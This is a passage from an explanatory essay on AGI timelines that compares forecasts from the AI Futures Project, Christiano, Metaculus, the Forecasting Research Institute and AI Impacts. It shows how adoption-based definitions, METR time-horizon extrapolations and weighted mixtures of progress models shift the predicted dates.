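Suppose a laboratory builds an AI at the start of 2030 that can do nearly all cognitive work. By the capability definition, AGI arrives in 2030 however few people use it. The table shows when AGI would arrive if it instead meant that half of the eventual users had adopted such a system, at three adoption speeds from the history above. The second row uses the averages for developed countries in *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, and the third counts from the first power stations.

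| Speed of diffusion | Half of eventual users | 90% of eventual users |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.03, q = 0.38 | 2036 | 2041 |
| p = 0.001, q = 0.51 | 2042 | 2046 |
| Electric motors in factories | Late 2060s | – |

Two people who agree completely about the technology could therefore give dates more than 35 years apart. An economic threshold such as faster growth or higher productivity could take even longer to reach, because firms would have to reorganise after adopting the system.

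The delay could also be shorter than in the table. Firms are already learning to work with weaker AI, so diffusion would not start from zero in 2030. An AI that could do a whole job might require less reorganisation than today's tools, since a firm could give work to it much as it would to a remote contractor. Unlike an electric motor in a factory, the AI might also help carry out any reorganisation that was still needed.

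AGI may never arrive under some economic definitions. One definition requires it to perform every economically valuable task, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the set of valuable tasks to keep changing. Once a machine does a task cheaply, the task loses much of its value and people turn to other tasks.

Slow diffusion can still delay the capability itself, but only by limiting the money or data that developers get from users. If every remaining internet user adopted ChatGPT and brought in as much money as a current user does, its revenue would grow about fivefold. OpenAI's computing power has been growing fourfold a year. Even if each dollar bought about 50% more computing power every year, a fivefold rise in revenue would pay for only about 20 months of growth at that rate. To sustain that rate for longer, people would have to use AI for more valuable work, or investors would have to keep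 paying ahead of revenue. If neither happened, computing power would grow more slowly, and capabilities probably would too.

Data matters most for skills that AI can't practise in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a feedback loop in which wider use helps developers build better products, which attract more use. A model can practise mathematics with a program that checks its proofs, but to learn how a hospital or law firm handles an unusual case, it may need real cases that the organisation may refuse to share. If AGI depends on many such skills, slow adoption would delay the development of AGI as well as its spread. But if a model can learn a new job from a few weeks of experience, as a good employee does, its developer would need only a handful of willing employers to show that it works.

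## What dates do forecasters reach, and which assumptions drive them?

Even forecasts that cover only when AGI will be developed, and not how long it will take to spread, range from 2027 to 2050. A calculation with METR's time horizon shows how much the assumed shape of progress alone can change the forecast date.

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or seven doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches a working year in September 2028, and if each takes seven months, it does so in June 2030. The table also includes three other paths and two other thresholds, which are a working month and the 125 years of work that the AI Futures Project's forecasts have linked to an automated coder.

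| Path of the horizon from May 2026 | One month (167 hours) | One year (2,000 hours) | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling 4 months, each 10% shorter | May 2027 | February 2028 | Late 2028 |
| Every doubling 4 months | June 2027 | September 2028 | January 2031 |
| Every doubling 7 months | April 2028 | June 2030 | July 2034 |
| First doubling 4 months, each 20% longer | October 2027 | August 2030 | Early 2046 |
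| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | July 2027 | Never | Never |

All five paths reach a working month within a year of one another. Only four reach a working year, at dates up to two and a half years apart, and those four reach 125 years of work at dates up to 17 years apart. The shape of progress hardly affects the date of AGI if AGI needs only a little more than current systems can do, but it matters more than almost anything else if AGI needs far more.

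The starting value is also uncertain, because sixteen hours is only a lower bound. If the true horizon was 32 hours, the steady paths reach every threshold one doubling sooner. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results while treating the human completion times as uncertain. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would make horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which adds up to less than three months over seven doublings. These errors are small compared with the effect of choosing a different curve.

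The threshold is a bigger problem because nobody has shown that a one-year horizon on METR's tasks amounts to AGI. If AGI required a one-year horizon on real research work, and the 33-fold gap Naam found at OpenAI stayed the same, the forecast date, assuming four-month doublings, would move from September 2028 to May 2030.

### The main forecasts

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed short-timeline forecast. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI" would arrive before 2028. Such AI would be better than top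 human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

Paul Christiano, who argued for gradual progress in his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, now sees "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He did not give a median, but if every later year brought the same one-in-three chance, the median would fall in August 2028. His number comes from judgment. In a lecture on AI takeover risk the same month as the interview (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), he said he knew of no quantitative model or reference class that could supply a probability.

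In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel says he expects superintelligence by 2030. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes his prediction that by then AI will at least match the best human experts in every field.

Large groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel gave a median 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts therefore give AGI only about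 a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and their median without that condition would be later.

In July 2026, Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, listed a date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, and their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2042. AI Impacts uses that term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

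| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Condition | Assumed shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Several extrapolations, some with AI speeding up research |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Same | Acceleration |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI much better than humans at almost everything | About 1/3 by November 2027 | Development does not slow | Acceleration |
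| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None | Many views combined |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full cognitive range of the brain | 2028–2029 | None stated | Remaining gaps close soon |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | None stated | Acceleration |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None | Many views combined |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) | None stated | Runaway software progress unlikely soon |
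| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 (median) | No major disruption to science | Many views combined |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than strong professionals in all non-physical occupations | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) | AGI arrives before 2100 | Many views combined |

The earliest dates come from a small group of people, many of whom changed their minds after reading the same METR report on Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports a consensus among the people most worried about AI that extreme risks will arrive within a few years, though few of them yet expect a disaster in the next few months.

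### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only simulated paths that match METR's estimate for Anthropic | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each ECI point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
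| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Here a linear extrapolation gives an earlier date than an exponential one. The two track different quantities, so a linear forecast is not necessarily the more cautious one. Most of the simple methods leave out any further acceleration from automated research. They still give dates of 2027 or 2028 because they start from a recent pace that is already fast and assume the threshold is close.

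The first method includes the feedback. It runs many simulated futures and keeps only those in which AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the median remaining future, AI already has the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved the date later, because the futures that fit both figures accelerate less steeply.

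Most of these methods use data from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Anthropic's figures are wrong, most of the dates in the table are wrong in the same direction. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main measure for Anthropic.

The forecasts have also been unstable. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was around 2030. Three months later both expected it in 2027. Surprising evidence can justify such large changes, but they show that nobody should have had much confidence in the August dates, and the November dates could shift as much.

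### Definitions or shapes?

The effect of definitions is clearest when the same people date two milestones, as on Metaculus, where the two dates are four years apart. The weaker question asks for a single system that can, among other things, pass a Turing test and learn an old Atari game quickly. The harder one also asks for a system that can assemble a model car with suitable robotic equipment, so part of the gap comes from expectations about robotics.

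Wording can matter even more. In AI Impacts' previous survey, from 2023, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Such machines could do every occupation, so the 69-year gap must come largely from how people respond to the wording of the question. The exact year from any such survey is therefore not very informative.

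The AI Futures Project's date is more than twenty years earlier than that of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, even though its milestone is harder to reach. Its top-expert-dominating AI has to beat the best experts, while the Institute's panel was asked about AGI that has to beat a 90th-percentile professional, so the definitions can't explain the gap. Some of it comes from timing, because the Institute questioned its panel in April and May, before METR's report. The rest has to come from different beliefs about how AI will progress.

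Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo attribute their disagreement to how much each believes in a software-only singularity. In a discussion with Patel, Erdil explained this as the idea that AI could keep making AI research more efficient, with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data, for long enough to achieve something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agreed that this is not a huge difference in probability, although Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

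### Have forecasters been too slow or too fast?

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd, 2026). Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but someone who read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have forecast well.

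| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
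| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | Claimed in September 2026, not yet validated |

Todd's forecasts were more aggressive than most, but they were still far too low on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

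In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, the Forecasting Research Institute also said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its own panel was substantially underestimating progress.

People close to the field also missed the recent acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. Cotra's forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 had a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. By May, METR's minimum estimate for Mythos had already passed her 20th percentile.

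*AI 2027* did comparatively well. Todd cites an August 2026 estimate by the AI Futures Project that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario came out in April 2025 and has a superhuman AI researcher arriving 29 months later, in September 2027. At 70% to 90% of that pace, the researcher would arrive between December 2027 and September 2028. Some things have moved faster. The scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's estimate is right, the speedup of research from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

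These grades come partly from the scenario's own creators and depend on which predictions are counted. In Naam's data, for example, OpenAI's agents were far behind the scenario on long research tasks. Todd notes that the creators depicted the course of events they thought most likely, which was earlier than their median. The most likely date comes before the median when a few possible delays are very long, so a reader who took the scenario's dates as medians would have thought the forecast was earlier than it was.

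### Does skill with benchmarks carry over to AGI?

Todd's results are less informative than the number of questions suggests, because the questions cover the same 18 months and many depended on whether the faster trend would continue. Anyone who guessed "fast" every time would have scored well, even a forecaster who expected AGI in 2027 because of a mistaken theory.

Predicting benchmark scores correctly is also little help in predicting whether models can replace staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models with the highest ECI scores. Part of the reason may be that reinforcement learning needs clear and fairly quick feedback on each attempt. Newsroom America notes that in much work, including deciding what to research next, feedback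 is neither clear nor quick.

Todd and most other forecasters, including those who underestimated benchmark progress, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

The forecast date for AGI depends heavily on whether the errors carry over. Within 13 months, roughly a quarter of the time Todd had allowed, AI almost reached the FrontierMath score he had expected in 2030. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts were wrong in the same proportion, their 24-year wait would shrink to six years, and their date would move from 2050 to 2032. Nobody has shown that the correction should transfer like this. But experts who expect AGI late because they thought AI would need decades to become good at mathematics and programming have lost that reason and should move their dates earlier.

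The AI Impacts survey gives another reason to doubt that long-range dates follow from a consistent view of progress. The researchers' median date for solving a famous open problem in mathematics was 2054, twelve years after their median for machines that outperform people at every task. A machine could be better than any mathematician and still fail to solve the problem for years, but that would be strange to expect of machines that can also do all the work of AI researchers.

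### Combining several shapes

Since the data don't single out one curve, a forecaster can give each plausible model of progress a weight and average the probabilities:

P(AGI by year t) = w1 P1(t) + w2 P2(t) + w3 P3(t)

The weights w add up to 1, and each P is the chance of AGI by year t if that model is right. The average should be of probabilities, not dates, because a model with a ceiling may give no date. Each model also needs its own spread to allow for errors in the starting point, threshold and growth rate.

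The numbers below are invented. In the first model, weighted 25%, AI research feeds back on itself. In the second, weighted 40%, recent progress continues steadily. In the third, weighted 35%, progress slows down or stalls until missing breakthroughs arrive.

| AGI by the end of | Feedback | Steady | Slowdown | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 21% |
| 2030 | 90% | 40% | 4% | 40% |
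| 2035 | 99% | 85% | 18% | 65% |
| 2040 | 100% | 95% | 36% | 76% |
| 2050 | 100% | 99% | 65% | 87% |

The combined median is late 2032, with a one-in-five chance that AGI arrives within about two years and a 13% chance that it doesn't arrive by 2050. The median alone is therefore a poor guide for someone preparing for AGI. The distribution is skewed because AGI can arrive at most a few years before the median but decades after it.

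Two people who accept all three models can still reach very different medians by weighting them differently. Weights of 50%, 30% and 20% put the median in the spring of 2030, while 10%, 30% and 60% put it in 2037. This explains how Kokotajlo and Erdil can give fairly close probabilities of an early arrival but dates more than a decade apart. The median falls in the early period if someone gives an early arrival slightly more than 50%, but if they give it 20%, the median depends almost entirely on how slow they expect progress to be otherwise.

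When new evidence arrives, a forecaster multiplies each model's weight by the probability of that evidence under the model, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Evidence is useful when its probability differs greatly between models, and the success of AI agents at real research is a good candidate.

OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. If the rate kept rising at the same pace on the logistic scale the ECI uses, it would reach about 62% by April 2027. It would reach 83% at twice that pace and 48% at half.

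If the result is at least 80%, and this outcome had probabilities of 50%, 15% and 5% under the three models, the weight on feedback would rise from 25% to 62% and the median would move from late 2032 to mid-2029. If the result is below 50%, and that outcome had probabilities of 5%, 25% and 50%, the weight would fall to 4% and the median would move to late 2037. The median could therefore differ by eight years depending on this one result, but only if OpenAI keeps the mix of tasks constant.
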